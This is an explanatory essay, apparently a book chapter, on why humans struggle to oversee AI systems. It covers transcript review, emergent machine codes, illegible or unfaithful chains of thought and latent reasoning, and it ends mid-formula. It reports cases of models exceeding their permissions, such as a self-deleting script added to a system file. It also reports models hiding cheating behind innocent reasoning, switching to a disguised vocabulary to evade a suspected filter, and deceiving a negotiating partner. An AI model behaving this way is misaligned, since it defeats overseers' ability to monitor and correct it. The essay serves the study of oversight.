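If the agents ran day and night and each reader worked 40 of the 168 hours in a week, the employer would need nearly 79,000 readers. Real agents spend some time waiting for other programs, so the true number would be lower, but no company could come close to reading everything.

Reading a random sample works well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If a fraction *f* of the transcripts contains a certain kind of misconduct, the chance of finding at least one case among *n* transcripts is

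1 − (1 − f)^n

If one in every 10,000 transcripts contains misconduct, someone who reads 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding any. They would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance.

Developers therefore use models to do much of the reading. The AI company Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) in June with the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It describes a review of Mythos 5's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Two earlier models summarised several hundred thousand transcripts by recursive summarisation (summarising a long text in pieces, then summarising the summaries) and rated every summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

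Reading everything would have been impractical. Even if there were only 300,000 transcripts of 1,000 words each, one person would need about 21,000 hours to read them, or ten years of full-time work. Anthropic says its whole alignment assessment, which included this review, took "over a hundred hours" of expert time.

The method revealed that Mythos 5 had sometimes recovered the answers to its tasks from leftover files, and that some of its reasoning was close to illegible. The review found no clear case in which the model acted deceptively without at least roughly aiming to solve the task. How reassuring that is depends on whether the summarising models would have recognised such a case and mentioned it. A researcher who sees nothing odd in a 100-word summary of a 10,000-word transcript has little reason to open the original. Developers can test a summariser by planting misconduct in transcripts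 and counting how much it reports, but they can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

Anthropic also gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was fair. The model answered that it was, but referred to "my alignment properties", although the assessment was of Mythos 5. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable, but slightly warmer in tone than the model's own list of concerns seemed to merit. Its staff could catch these faults because the review was a few paragraphs long and they knew the subject well, but they could not check several hundred thousand summaries as carefully.

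### Reading the record and pausing the machine

Speed alone doesn't have to prevent understanding if people can study a record afterwards. If machines write a proof in a few days, for example, people can still read it years later. In the studies of price jumps, a good record let researchers test and correct one another's explanations long after the trades.

Such study depends on a complete record that the machine cannot tamper with. Anthropic uses an automated system to examine transcripts of most internal use of its models after the event. In one test, Mythos 5 lacked permission to edit the files it needed, so it added a script to a system file. The script would grant the model access and then delete itself. The model told the user what it had done, and the transcript preserved the evidence. Someone who inspected only the system file after the script ran would have found no trace of it.

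Pausing a machine gives people time, but it loses the speed that made the machine attractive. Suppose an agent takes one second over each action and a person takes ten seconds to approve it, eleven in all. An agent ten times faster reduces the total only to 10.1 seconds, a saving of about 8 per cent. Human review is then the bottleneck, and anyone competing on speed has a strong reason to drop it. Johnson and colleagues mention a new transatlantic cable meant to save traders five milliseconds, and a firm willing to pay for that will not wait for a person to approve each trade.

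Reading the record later is enough only if people can repair the damage. Braun and colleagues note that exchanges cancelled some of the trades of 6 May 2010 later that day. The exchanges could do this because a trade is an entry in a ledger. People can't undo the spread of a secret or a missile strike. Wiener expected that learning machines might one day decide when to launch a nuclear attack. They would have to learn from war games, because humanity probably wouldn't survive enough real wars to teach them. He concluded that where people can't interfere in time, they had better be sure that the machine's purpose is the one they "really desire".

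A less demanding precaution is to require human approval only for irreversible actions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and five are irreversible, a person can examine those five properly and leave the rest for later review. This works when the danger lies in single actions that people can identify beforehand. It would not have helped in 2010, when the selling program did its damage through a long series of ordinary orders, none of which would have looked worth stopping.

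## Codes that machines develop between themselves

A record of what machines did is useful only if someone can read it, and machines may send one another messages in a code that no person has designed or learned. Since about 2016, researchers have been able to explore Dyson's idea about languages inside networks on a small scale, by training programs to cooperate and then examining the messages they send.

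### Why any consistent code will do

Many of these experiments use a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis devised to explain how signals could acquire meanings by convention. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) describes the game as having a sender, a receiver, and sets of situations, signals and responses. The sender sees something the receiver can't and sends a signal. The receiver acts on the signal, and both earn a reward if the action suits the situation.

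Suppose the sender sees a hat or a book, equally often, and can send only 0 or 1. The receiver then picks "hat" or "book", and both players earn a point if the choice is right. The sender has four possible rules: 0 for hat and 1 for book, the reverse, always 0, or always 1. The receiver also has four, which makes 16 combinations. In two of them the players share a code and the receiver is always right. In another two they use opposite codes and the receiver is always wrong. In the other 12, the sender ignores the object or the receiver ignores the signal, so the receiver is right half the time.

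The two successful codes bring the same reward, so only chance can determine which one develops. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the learning process with urns. The sender has one urn for the hat and one for the book, and each starts with a marble marked 0 and a marble marked 1. To choose a signal, the sender draws a marble from the urn for that object. After a success, it returns the marble and adds another with the same mark. One success with 0 for the hat raises the chance of sending 0 for the hat from 1/2 to 2/3, so signals that succeed early by luck tend to be used more often later.

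With *n* objects and *n* symbols, there are *n*! perfect codes, or 3,628,800 for ten objects. Even if one of them matched English, all the others would earn the same reward. Programs that have already learned English start with a strong bias toward it, but rewarding only success does nothing to preserve that bias.

### Facebook's negotiating programs

Researchers at Facebook ran into this problem when they trained programs to divide five to seven books, hats and balls between themselves by exchanging messages (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017, *Deal or No Deal?*). Each program had its own private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and programs that failed to agree earned nothing. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, and then were trained by reinforcement learning to win more points.

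When both programs kept learning from each other, their English became ungrammatical. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduces a conversation in which one program kept repeating that balls "have zero to me", followed by a long string of "to me"s. The other replied with fragments such as "you i everything else". Snopes quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, as explaining that "there was no reward to sticking to English language." The score depended only on how the programs divided the items, so a program lost no points for an odd phrase if its partner had adapted to it.

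It is uncertain how much of this was a code. Batra suggested that a program might repeat a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. But the line about balls repeats "to me" eight times, more than the number of items in any negotiation. Language Log compares the text to Google Translate's output for nonsense input, which suggests a malfunction. However, a Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal.

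The researchers prevented the problem in two ways. They let only one program learn during practice and kept its partner fixed as an imitation of a human negotiator, so the partner could not adapt to strange messages. They also made one update for imitating the human conversations after every four updates for winning points. The best program averaged 8.3 points against 4.2 for a program that had only learned to imitate. It wrote mostly fluent English, but it sometimes deceived its partner by claiming to want a worthless item so that it could give the item up later as a concession.

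Facebook said in its announcement on 14 June that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". Newspapers turned this into a scare about six weeks later. Gizmodo collected headlines about engineers panicking and pulling the plug, and one that read "Did we humans just create Frankenstein?" An Australian television channel announced an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). Mike Lewis, the study's first author, told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The team had stopped some experiments because it wanted programs that could talk to people. He called the invented usage neither important nor particularly surprising, and the signalling game shows why it was unsurprising.

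### When a code has reusable parts

Facebook's programs began with English, but in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) studied programs that began with no language. They wanted to know when such programs would develop a compositional code, in which the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts, as the meaning of "red square" follows from those of "red" and "square".

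Their game had 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. One program, the answerer, saw an object, and the other, the questioner, had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer sent one back. The researchers trained the programs on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

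When each program had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, like a serial number. This worked perfectly for familiar objects, but new objects had no assigned pair, and the questioner got both attributes right only 25.6 per cent of the time. Kottur and colleagues then cut the questioner's symbols to three, one for each attribute, and the answerer's to 12, one for each colour, shape and style. The programs still did not use the symbols that way. The meaning of an answer depended on the round and the task, and accuracy on new objects rose only to 38.5 per cent.

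A compositional code appeared when the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4 per cent, and the researchers could write out a dictionary of the code. For instance, the questioner used "Y" to ask for the shape, and the answer "2" then meant a square. The test set held only about 13 objects, so the exact percentages mean little, but the large differences fit the explanation.

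This is a reason to doubt that efficiency alone will make machine codes readable. These programs used the human-learnable code only when they lacked the memory and symbols for anything else, and modern language models have plenty of both. Language models do have the advantage of starting from human languages, which are already compositional.

### Translating "neuralese"

Big Think's *Facebook Catches Two Chatbots Speaking Their Own Language* quotes Batra as saying that there "aren't bilingual speakers of AI and human languages". A translator of machine codes therefore has no parallel texts to learn from. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposed a way around this, using programs that sent each other lists of 64 numbers instead of symbols. The paper called this artificial language "neuralese", a name now used well beyond experiments of this kind.

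In one of their games, two cars that can't see each other have to cross a small map without colliding. A list of numbers from one car might report its position or announce a turn. Andreas and colleagues reasoned that a machine message and a human message mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. They measured the mismatch between a machine message *z* and a human message *z′* as

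q(z, z′) = average of Σ β(x) × log[β(x) / β′(x)]

where β(x) is the probability that a listener who has received *z* gives to the speaker being in situation *x*, and β′(x) is the probability after *z′*. The sum runs over all the situations the speaker could be in, and the average is over the circumstances in which speakers would use the messages. The best translation is the human message with the lowest *q*, and *q* is zero if the beliefs are identical.

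Suppose a machine message leaves a listener 80 per cent sure that the other car is at the crossing. If the human phrase "at crossing" would make the listener 75 per cent sure, the mismatch in that circumstance is about 0.007 with natural logarithms. If "still waiting" would make the listener only 10 per cent sure, the mismatch is about 1.36, so "at crossing" is a much better translation.

The translation that best matches beliefs may not lead the listener to the right action. Andreas and colleagues imagine a machine with a word for "hexagon" and a human language that distinguishes only shapes with few sides from shapes with many. "Many" is the more accurate translation, but if the listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size, "few" may produce the right action. They chose accuracy because they wanted to help people understand the machine. They also proved that in a simplified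 game with one message, a rational listener and rewards from 0 to 1, translation lowers the average reward by at most √(2D) if *q* is at most *D*. When *D* is 0.007, that limit is about 0.12.

The method worked well when the subject was simple. *Translating Neuralese* tested it on a simulated human listener that had to choose between two possibilities, so guessing would be right half the time. The listener was right 86 per cent of the time with translated machine messages about colours and 83 per cent with human ones. For pictures of birds the figures were 75 and 77 per cent, but in the driving game they were 57 and 77 per cent. Translation also hardly helped the cars to finish. They completed 67 per cent of the task with it and 64 per cent with randomly chosen phrases.

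The translator was also limited to phrases that people had used. For birds, these were the 50 most common two-word phrases in a set of descriptions. If a machine message had a meaning that none of these phrases covered, the method would still return the nearest one, although a high *q* would at least give a warning.

Later work removed some of these limits. Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, found simple operations on the numbers in a machine's messages that corresponded to "not", "and" and "or", which suggests that such codes can have some grammar. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, applied methods for translating between human languages without parallel texts to codes that machines had invented. They found the codes easier to translate when the agents had to talk about more varied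 things.

### Shorthand between language models

Language-model agents can also invent codes and describe them in English. In *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026), agents design compact sets of symbols with rules for their use, and an evolutionary process favours those that give correct answers in fewer tokens. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models can develop variants of language that may be more efficient than ordinary language, but these models were explicitly told to do so.

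*From Signals to Structure* (2026) returns to the signalling game. Its instructions forbid ordinary language in the messages but ask the sender for a reason of up to 20 words. In a sample output, the sender's reason is that "A B A" stands for a small red circle. Such an explanation may be wrong, but researchers can check it against the messages and the objects, which makes this one of the easier kinds of machine code to decipher.

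### Sending activations instead of words

Agents can also pass activations to one another instead of words. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods. A token chosen from a list of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. Liu puts the raw capacity of a single row of activations at more than 40,000 bits. A model may use only a small part of that capacity, but the row can include alternatives and uncertainty that are lost when the model picks one token.

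Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, ran one model up to its 26th layer and copied the last row of numbers from that layer into the same layer of a second model, which then continued running as usual. In one test, the first model read that Alice was at the Acropolis, and the second had to say which country she was in. With a small model in both roles, the second was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent when the first sent a written message and 0 per cent when it sent nothing.

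Ramesh and Li also compared the method with written debate between two different models. Exchanging activations did better on some tests, such as a public relations exam (74 per cent against 63), and used less than a quarter of the computation. On school mathematics problems, however, it scored 64 per cent against 75 for debate, probably because written steps help a model with arithmetic and a single copied row contains no such steps.

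Other methods transfer a model's cache, the numbers it stores about each earlier token for use in attention. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, trained a small adapter to compress one model's cache and convert it for another. In early experiments this was 8.5 times faster than sending text and produced 23 per cent more exactly correct answers. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that copies of the same model can share caches directly, while different models generally need conversion. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) tries direct transfer between models of different sizes whose caches have the same shape.

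A model may score better after receiving another model's message without using its content. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by replacing the message with one that the sender had produced for a different question. On a set of mathematics problems, the correct message raised a small model's score by 15 percentage points, but the wrong message still raised it by 8.3, so only 6.7 points depended on the content. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which latent channels matched text but never did better. The paper also describes text as the only channel that deployed systems of agents use, so any advantage of latent channels has not yet been large enough to displace words.

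People have made much less progress in decoding these messages than in decoding invented symbols. Zhang and Emu's test shows how much the content matters but not what it is. People might also need a new dictionary for each channel. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) trained agents to exchange numbers for particular tasks and found no detectable benefit in its first attempt to reuse a channel on different tasks. It concludes that the agents learned to communicate but did not develop a general language.

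Ramesh and Li suggest translating activations by the beliefs they produce in the receiving model, as Andreas and colleagues did. Researchers could give a copy of the receiver the same activations and ask it questions in English. This would be harder than in the driving game, which had a short list of possible situations to compare, because two language models might be exchanging information about almost anything.

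## Written reasoning that drifts away from ordinary language

A model that writes a chain of thought is in effect sending messages to itself. Facebook's negotiating programs stopped writing grammatically when they adapted to each other and nobody scored their English. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought creates a similar situation.

### How training changes the text

When developers score only the final answer, a verbal habit that makes no difference to it can spread by luck. Suppose a model begins 20 per cent of its steps with some odd word, and each update of the weights moves that share up or down by 0.1 percentage points at random. Most of the moves cancel out, but after *n* updates the share will typically have shifted by about

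0.1 × √n

percentage points, or 10 points after 10,000 updates. Researchers call this kind of gradual change semantic drift, and it can affect what a word means as well as how often it appears.

Long chains of thought are expensive to run, so developers may penalize length during training, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its model V3.2. Such a penalty pushes in one direction, and a steady push of only 0.005 percentage points per update would add up to 50 percentage points after 10,000 updates, far more than chance would produce. V3.2's reasoning becomes clipped as it goes on, starting in nearly complete sentences and later dropping verbs and the spaces after commas.

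Habits can also pass from one model to the next. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers may train a new model on reasoning that an earlier one wrote, and the new model picks up the style along with the methods. This can preserve plain English as easily as odd phrases.

Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, compares this drift with the history of English. Speakers constantly shorten words and put them to new uses, but listeners have to understand them, which slows change so much that King Alfred's English took about a thousand years to become unreadable. A chain of thought's score doesn't depend on whether people can understand it, but the model itself has to understand it, and the model learned to read from human text. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) found in *All Code, No Thought* that models reason poorly in codes that are rare in their training data. A model that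 drifted too far from familiar language should therefore get fewer answers right, at least until training had adjusted its reading along with its writing.

### Attempts to keep reasoning readable

DeepSeek's R1-Zero (January 2025) is the best-known example of training without safeguards for readability. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a model trained only to predict text, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. R1-Zero became good at mathematics, but DeepSeek reported that its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed several languages.

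DeepSeek first trained its next model, R1, on several thousand readable examples. During reinforcement learning, it also added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language, even though this slightly reduced accuracy.

Such a reward has to outweigh any advantage that training gives to less readable text. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, loses 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens, and gains a bonus of *b* multiplied by the share of its words that are in English. A correct attempt of 2,000 tokens, all in English, scores 1 − 0.2 + *b*. A correct attempt of 1,200 tokens, with 80 per cent of its words in English, scores 1 − 0.12 + 0.8*b*. The all-English attempt scores higher only if *b* is greater than 0.4. With a smaller bonus, training would still favour the mixed text.

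Counting English words is also a crude test of readability, since a meaningless string of them would earn the full bonus. A developer could have another model grade the reasoning for clarity instead, but this has a known risk. Andresen describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues on a model that sometimes cheated at programming tasks. A monitor given only the code caught about 60 per cent of the most common tricks, and one also given the chain of thought caught 95 per cent. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the model learned to produce innocent-looking reasoning and continued to cheat. Rewarding clarity differs from penalising signs of cheating, but it could have a similar effect if the grader gives reassuring text higher scores.

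### The vocabulary of o3

Most of the strange words in the reasoning of OpenAI's 2025 model o3 are English. In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published extracts in which o3 wrote phrases such as "synergy customizing illusions". According to Andresen, readers have worked out some of the vocabulary. "Watchers" apparently means human overseers, "fudge" means sabotage and "cunning" means getting round a constraint. "Overshadows" and "illusions" seem to change meaning with the context, and readers have not been able to interpret some combinations.

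The words were too common to be occasional slips. In reasoning about a set of difficult science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text.

o3's written reasoning had two separate problems. It used familiar words in new senses, and it sometimes repeated words or whole phrases with no apparent purpose. An earlier version of o3, from before its safety training, also used words in new senses but repeated itself much less. The repetition seems to have come largely from the safety training, in which OpenAI trained the model on examples of reasoning. Training on chosen examples is supposed to keep reasoning readable, but here it appears to have made some of it harder to read.

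Andresen thinks that OpenAI's later models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, became steadily more legible, which suggests deliberate correction, but the evidence is mixed. Extracts from tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by the research organisation METR still contain "illusions" and "marinade", two of o3's favourite words. Training the later models on reasoning from o3 would explain the shared vocabulary, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it did this. Apollo Research found that 0.55 per cent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. Many of these foreign words made sense in context, but they were more frequent when the model was stuck in a loop.

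### Mythos 5 and the card puzzle

The most extreme published example comes from Anthropic's review of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning. Near the end of training, Mythos 5 would begin a card puzzle in ordinary language, but in most of the attempts with long reasoning its text gradually became incomprehensible. It filled with invented jargon, arrows, hyphens in place of spaces, and emojis. The published extract includes the German word "verdammt" ("damn") and ends with "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH".

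Anthropic provides no key to the notation, but the puzzle resembles the solitaire game FreeCell, so anyone who knows that game can work out some of it. In FreeCell, the player moves cards between columns and can set single cards aside in a few spaces called cells.

| In the transcript | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| K♣→t2 | Move the king of clubs to column 2 |
| 2♣→cell | Park the two of clubs in a cell |
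| t8-dig | Clear cards from column 8 to reach those underneath |
| {6♠ 9♥}+1 | The six of spades and nine of hearts are in cells, and one cell is empty |
| ⟸ | Depends on |
| 💀 | Dead end |

The numbers support this reading. The transcript has one card in braces followed by "+2", then two cards followed by "+1", then three cards followed by "FULL", so this version of the game evidently has three cells. Elsewhere it lists four cards that would need cells at the same time, followed by "FOUR" and a row of skulls. When the cells are full, it gives the "chunk-cap" as 1, which fits the FreeCell rule that the longest run a player can move is one card more than the number of empty cells.

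At least this part of the text is therefore shorthand, not gibberish. The model was trying different orders of moves and running out of cells each time. But checking the argument is much harder than recognising some symbols, because a reader would have to know the layout of the cards and keep track of several overlapping plans. Some phrases also remain obscure even in context.

Mythos 5 typically went back to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or addressed a person, so someone who read only the final message could not tell that the reasoning had been unreadable.

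The card puzzle was an extreme case, and Anthropic found illegible reasoning in only a few training environments. A milder example comes from Anthropic's behavioural audit, in which another model ran about 2,900 simulated test sessions. In the middle of an English phrase about a backup file, Mythos 5 used the Chinese word 证明, which roughly means "prove". Across the audit, illegible reasoning was clearly more common in Mythos 5 than in three earlier Anthropic models.

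Anthropic also recorded a deliberate change of vocabulary. The company had accidentally started several copies of Mythos 5 in the same working directory, where they competed for resources and shut down one another's processes. Some copies wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for certain words, and switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This was a single incident in a faulty setup, but it shows that reasoning can become harder to read without gradual drift when a model tries to avoid a monitor.

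By September 2026 the problem had eased. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic says illegible reasoning was less common than in Mythos 5 but slightly more common than in Opus 5, another recent model. However, Mythos 5.1 was better than almost every earlier model at controlling the contents of its reasoning when instructed to, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found that these models, released in November, communicated more clearly. That finding is about what the models write for users, and a model can write clearly for users after reasoning illegibly, as Mythos 5 did.

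### Whether the strange text does useful work

Developers could train away the odd passages without loss if they are only clutter. But if the passages help a model find answers, removing them would make it perform worse, and competition will make developers reluctant to accept that.

Jose (2025) studied the legibility of 14 models' reasoning in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was notably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to produce less legible reasoning. Reasoning was also less legible on harder questions.

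Jose then cut off the reasoning where it fell below a threshold of legibility and had the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent. A fall of that size would take a model from 80 right answers in 100 to about 38.

This is good evidence that something in the missing portion mattered, but it doesn't show that the strange words carried meaning. The cut may have removed sensible steps scattered among them, and it left the model with fewer tokens. Even meaningless tokens can help, because each one gives the model another round of computation. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 New York University study in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. A fairer comparison would replace the illegible passages with the same number of dots. If accuracy still fell, the content of those passages would be the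 likely reason.

Jose discusses several possible explanations, including hidden messages, leftover habits that no longer serve a purpose, and accidents of training. The transcripts in the previous sections suggest that the explanation varies. The count of cells in Mythos 5's card notation is accurate, but o3 repeated one exact phrase 14 times in a row, which is very unlikely to have been an efficient way to compute anything.

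Abbreviations that look efficient may not save any tokens. In puzzles about the order of events named after animals, V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. One passage in this shorthand took 92 tokens, three more than it would have with the names written out. The length penalty counts tokens, so if it had produced a new and more efficient code, that code should have used fewer of them.

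V3.2 seems instead to have copied the way people write hurried notes. Chinese phrases in models' reasoning sometimes contain a wrong character that sounds like the right one, a common mistake when people type Chinese phonetically. Language models don't use keyboards, so they must have learned such mistakes from people who do. This is some comfort to anyone worried about an alien language, since people can learn to read human shorthand, but other people's hurried notes can still be very hard to follow.

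Critics have also questioned whether Jose's results for R1 are representative. Some people who have read a great deal of R1's reasoning say that it is usually easy to follow. They suspected that the companies hosting the model for Jose had run it badly, but his reply suggested that this explanation was insufficient. On Jose's scale, where a higher number means less legible text, R1 scored 4.30, only slightly better than R1-Zero's 4.59, despite DeepSeek's readable examples and language reward. Either those training methods achieved very little, or the scale and the choice of questions missed an improvement that users noticed. The results show that such text occurs, but they are not a reliable estimate of how often R1 produces it in ordinary use.

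### Default result or faulty training

Researchers disagree about what these cases imply for future models. Some think that reasoning normally drifts when developers score only answers, and that it stays readable only if someone works to keep it readable. They point to R1-Zero and to the version of o3 from before its safety training. If they are right, readable reasoning is a reason to ask what the developer did to it.

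Others blame poor training methods. They note that o3's written reasoning was much stranger than that of models from other companies, including some that were more capable or had probably gone through more reinforcement learning. Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and several Chinese models mostly write in recognisable English. If strong reasoning required a private vocabulary, these models should have developed one too. A model that already writes clearly when reinforcement learning begins may keep doing so because it already reaches correct answers that way.

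The first group can reply that companies rarely disclose everything they do to a model's reasoning, so a model may be readable because of something its developer did. Anthropic says it directly trained the reasoning of earlier Claude models and stopped with Claude 4.5, but the newer models still learned from examples that the older ones had written. It also disclosed that technical errors had exposed the reasoning of Mythos 5 to scoring in a small fraction of training episodes. Claude's readability is therefore weak evidence of how readable a model's reasoning would be without any intervention.

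This reply is reasonable for any one model but less convincing as a general defence, because no observation can count against the theory if unreadable models confirm it and hidden interventions explain all the readable ones. Researchers could test the two views by training copies of the same model on the same problems, scoring only the answers, varying how readable the starting examples were, and publishing samples of the reasoning at regular intervals. Drift in every copy would favour the first view, while the second would look stronger if the copies that started with clear examples stayed clear.

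The existing evidence supports a position between the two. R1-Zero and o3 show that this kind of training can distort a model's language, but the many readable models show that developers can avoid severe distortion without giving up much ability. The two groups also disagree less than their arguments suggest, since neither expects models to invent a whole new language from scratch. The more realistic worry is that jargon, omitted steps and shifted meanings will gradually build up until the text takes so much effort to read that people stop reading it.

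### Finishing another model's reasoning

A reader's impression of clarity is an unreliable measure of legibility, because smooth prose can skip a hard step that ugly notation includes. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured legibility by giving weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and having them finish the task. They call this measure transfer utility.

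Suppose a weak model solves 30 out of 100 problems alone, 60 when given the first half of model A's reasoning, and only 35 when given the first half of model B's. Model A has written down more of what another model needs to continue. This simplified example shows why a short text can do badly on this test if it leaves out too much, even when every sentence in it is easy to read.

Roytburg and colleagues collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models on three tasks. Reasoning from the best-performing models and from the most efficient ones ranked lowest for transfer utility. Transfer utility also helped predict whether weak models could check a chain of thought in mathematics and logic, where each step depends on earlier ones. It was less informative for reasoning that relied mainly on facts.

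The result is worrying for anyone who plans to supervise more capable models with cheaper ones, as developers already do with text they have no time to read. But a more capable model may leave out a step because it can do that step in a single round, much as a mathematician writes "clearly" where a student would need half a page. The result therefore isn't evidence that the best models write in a strange language. Asking the model to write out more steps might solve the problem in such cases, though the text would be longer and cost more. Roytburg and colleagues also tested openly available reward models, programs that score text during training, and found that their scores did not track transfer utility. Training on those scores would not reliably produce reasoning that weaker models can use.

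Different things may help or hinder people and weak language models, so the experiment is better evidence about automated monitors than about human readers. Human readers also face final answers that are correct but too dense to follow.

### Readable text that misreports the computation

Even a chain of thought that anyone can follow may not show how the model reached its answer. For example, if 17 times 24 appeared in its training data, a model might recall 408 without calculating it and then write out steps that lead to that answer.

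Researchers can't easily compare a model's written reasoning with its computation, so they usually change the question or the reasoning and see what else changes. Andresen describes tests that added a misleading hint to a question, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The hint swayed the models' answers, but their reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention the professor. In another test, researchers inserted errors into a chain of thought or removed important steps. Models sometimes reached the correct answer anyway, which suggests they had not relied on the damaged text.

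Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied openly available models in 2025 and found that between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps in the models' mathematical reasoning had very little effect on the answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it may seem, because an unnecessary step can still be reported accurately. Someone who adds up a bill twice could skip the second addition and get the same total, but an account that mentioned both would be accurate. Still, a reader who has only the text can't tell which steps were unnecessary.

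Experiments by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's group raise a deeper doubt about whether written reasoning shows how a model reaches its answer. In 2025 the group replaced the correct reasoning in a model's training data with wrong or irrelevant reasoning, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Another model, trained only on correct reasoning, still sometimes wrote invalid steps and arrived at the right solution. Kambhampati compares chains of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful.

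Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of this sceptical research. He told Quanta Magazine that earlier failures came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would". As evidence he pointed to the published chain of thought for its 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. But OpenAI published a summary that two experts had rewritten with another of its models. Although the proof shows that the model can reach a correct and difficult result, readers can't tell from the summary whether the original text was faithful, or even readable. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' raw reasoning private.

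Some newer tests are more encouraging. Anthropic used a set of mathematics and physics questions that can be solved in only a few known ways. A model that answers correctly has presumably used one of them, so the relevant theorem should appear in its written reasoning. The theorem appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning about as often as in that of earlier Claude models, though Mythos 5's prose was denser. This suggests that the text still reflected the main line of argument on such problems, but it could include the right theorem and still omit something else that influenced the model.

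Anthropic's audit also includes a score for "unfaithful thinking", on which Mythos 5 did about as well as two of the three earlier models in the comparison. The score measures only whether the reasoning would greatly surprise someone who had seen just the model's message to the user, so a model would pass if its reasoning and message both left out the same influence.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined how well Mythos 5 could control its own reasoning. When given instructions such as avoiding certain words while answering difficult questions, the model complied 64 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 78 per cent for Mythos Preview. The absence of a suspicious word therefore proves little, although following an instruction is different from hiding something unprompted. In a separate test, the institute gave Mythos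 5 an ordinary task and a harmful one to carry out unnoticed. The model could often complete both without any written reasoning, but its harmful actions were then often less subtle.

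## Reasoning carried out in numbers instead of words

Mythos 5 could carry out some tasks without writing any reasoning, but the design of most language models limits how much they can do that way. Researchers have built models that avoid this limit by reasoning in their own activations, so they can work through a long problem without producing any text for people to read.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

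Nearly all leading language models are transformers, the design described earlier, in which numbers pass only upward through the layers. Attention lets layer 31, but not layer 5, use what layer 30 computed for earlier tokens. Results from the top layers reach the first layer only when the model writes a token, which the program then feeds back in.

Suppose a problem takes 200 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a model with 60 layers can do one step per layer. The model needs four passes through its layers, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least three times. Longer rows of numbers would let it do more work at the same time, but it still could not start a step before finishing the previous one.

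In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that this limit could help make AI safer. On hard enough tasks, they wrote, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can read that text by default because the model learned to write from human examples. A developer can therefore use a monitoring program to read the chain of thought and flag signs of misconduct. They called this opportunity "fragile", partly because new designs might let a model take many more steps in its activations before it writes anything.

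### One loop of recurrent depth

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model of this kind with 3.5 billion weights. It has only eight layers. The first two convert the text into rows of numbers, the middle four form a block that the program runs repeatedly, and the last two produce the probabilities for the next token. This design is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. With *r* loops, the computation is

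e = P(x)

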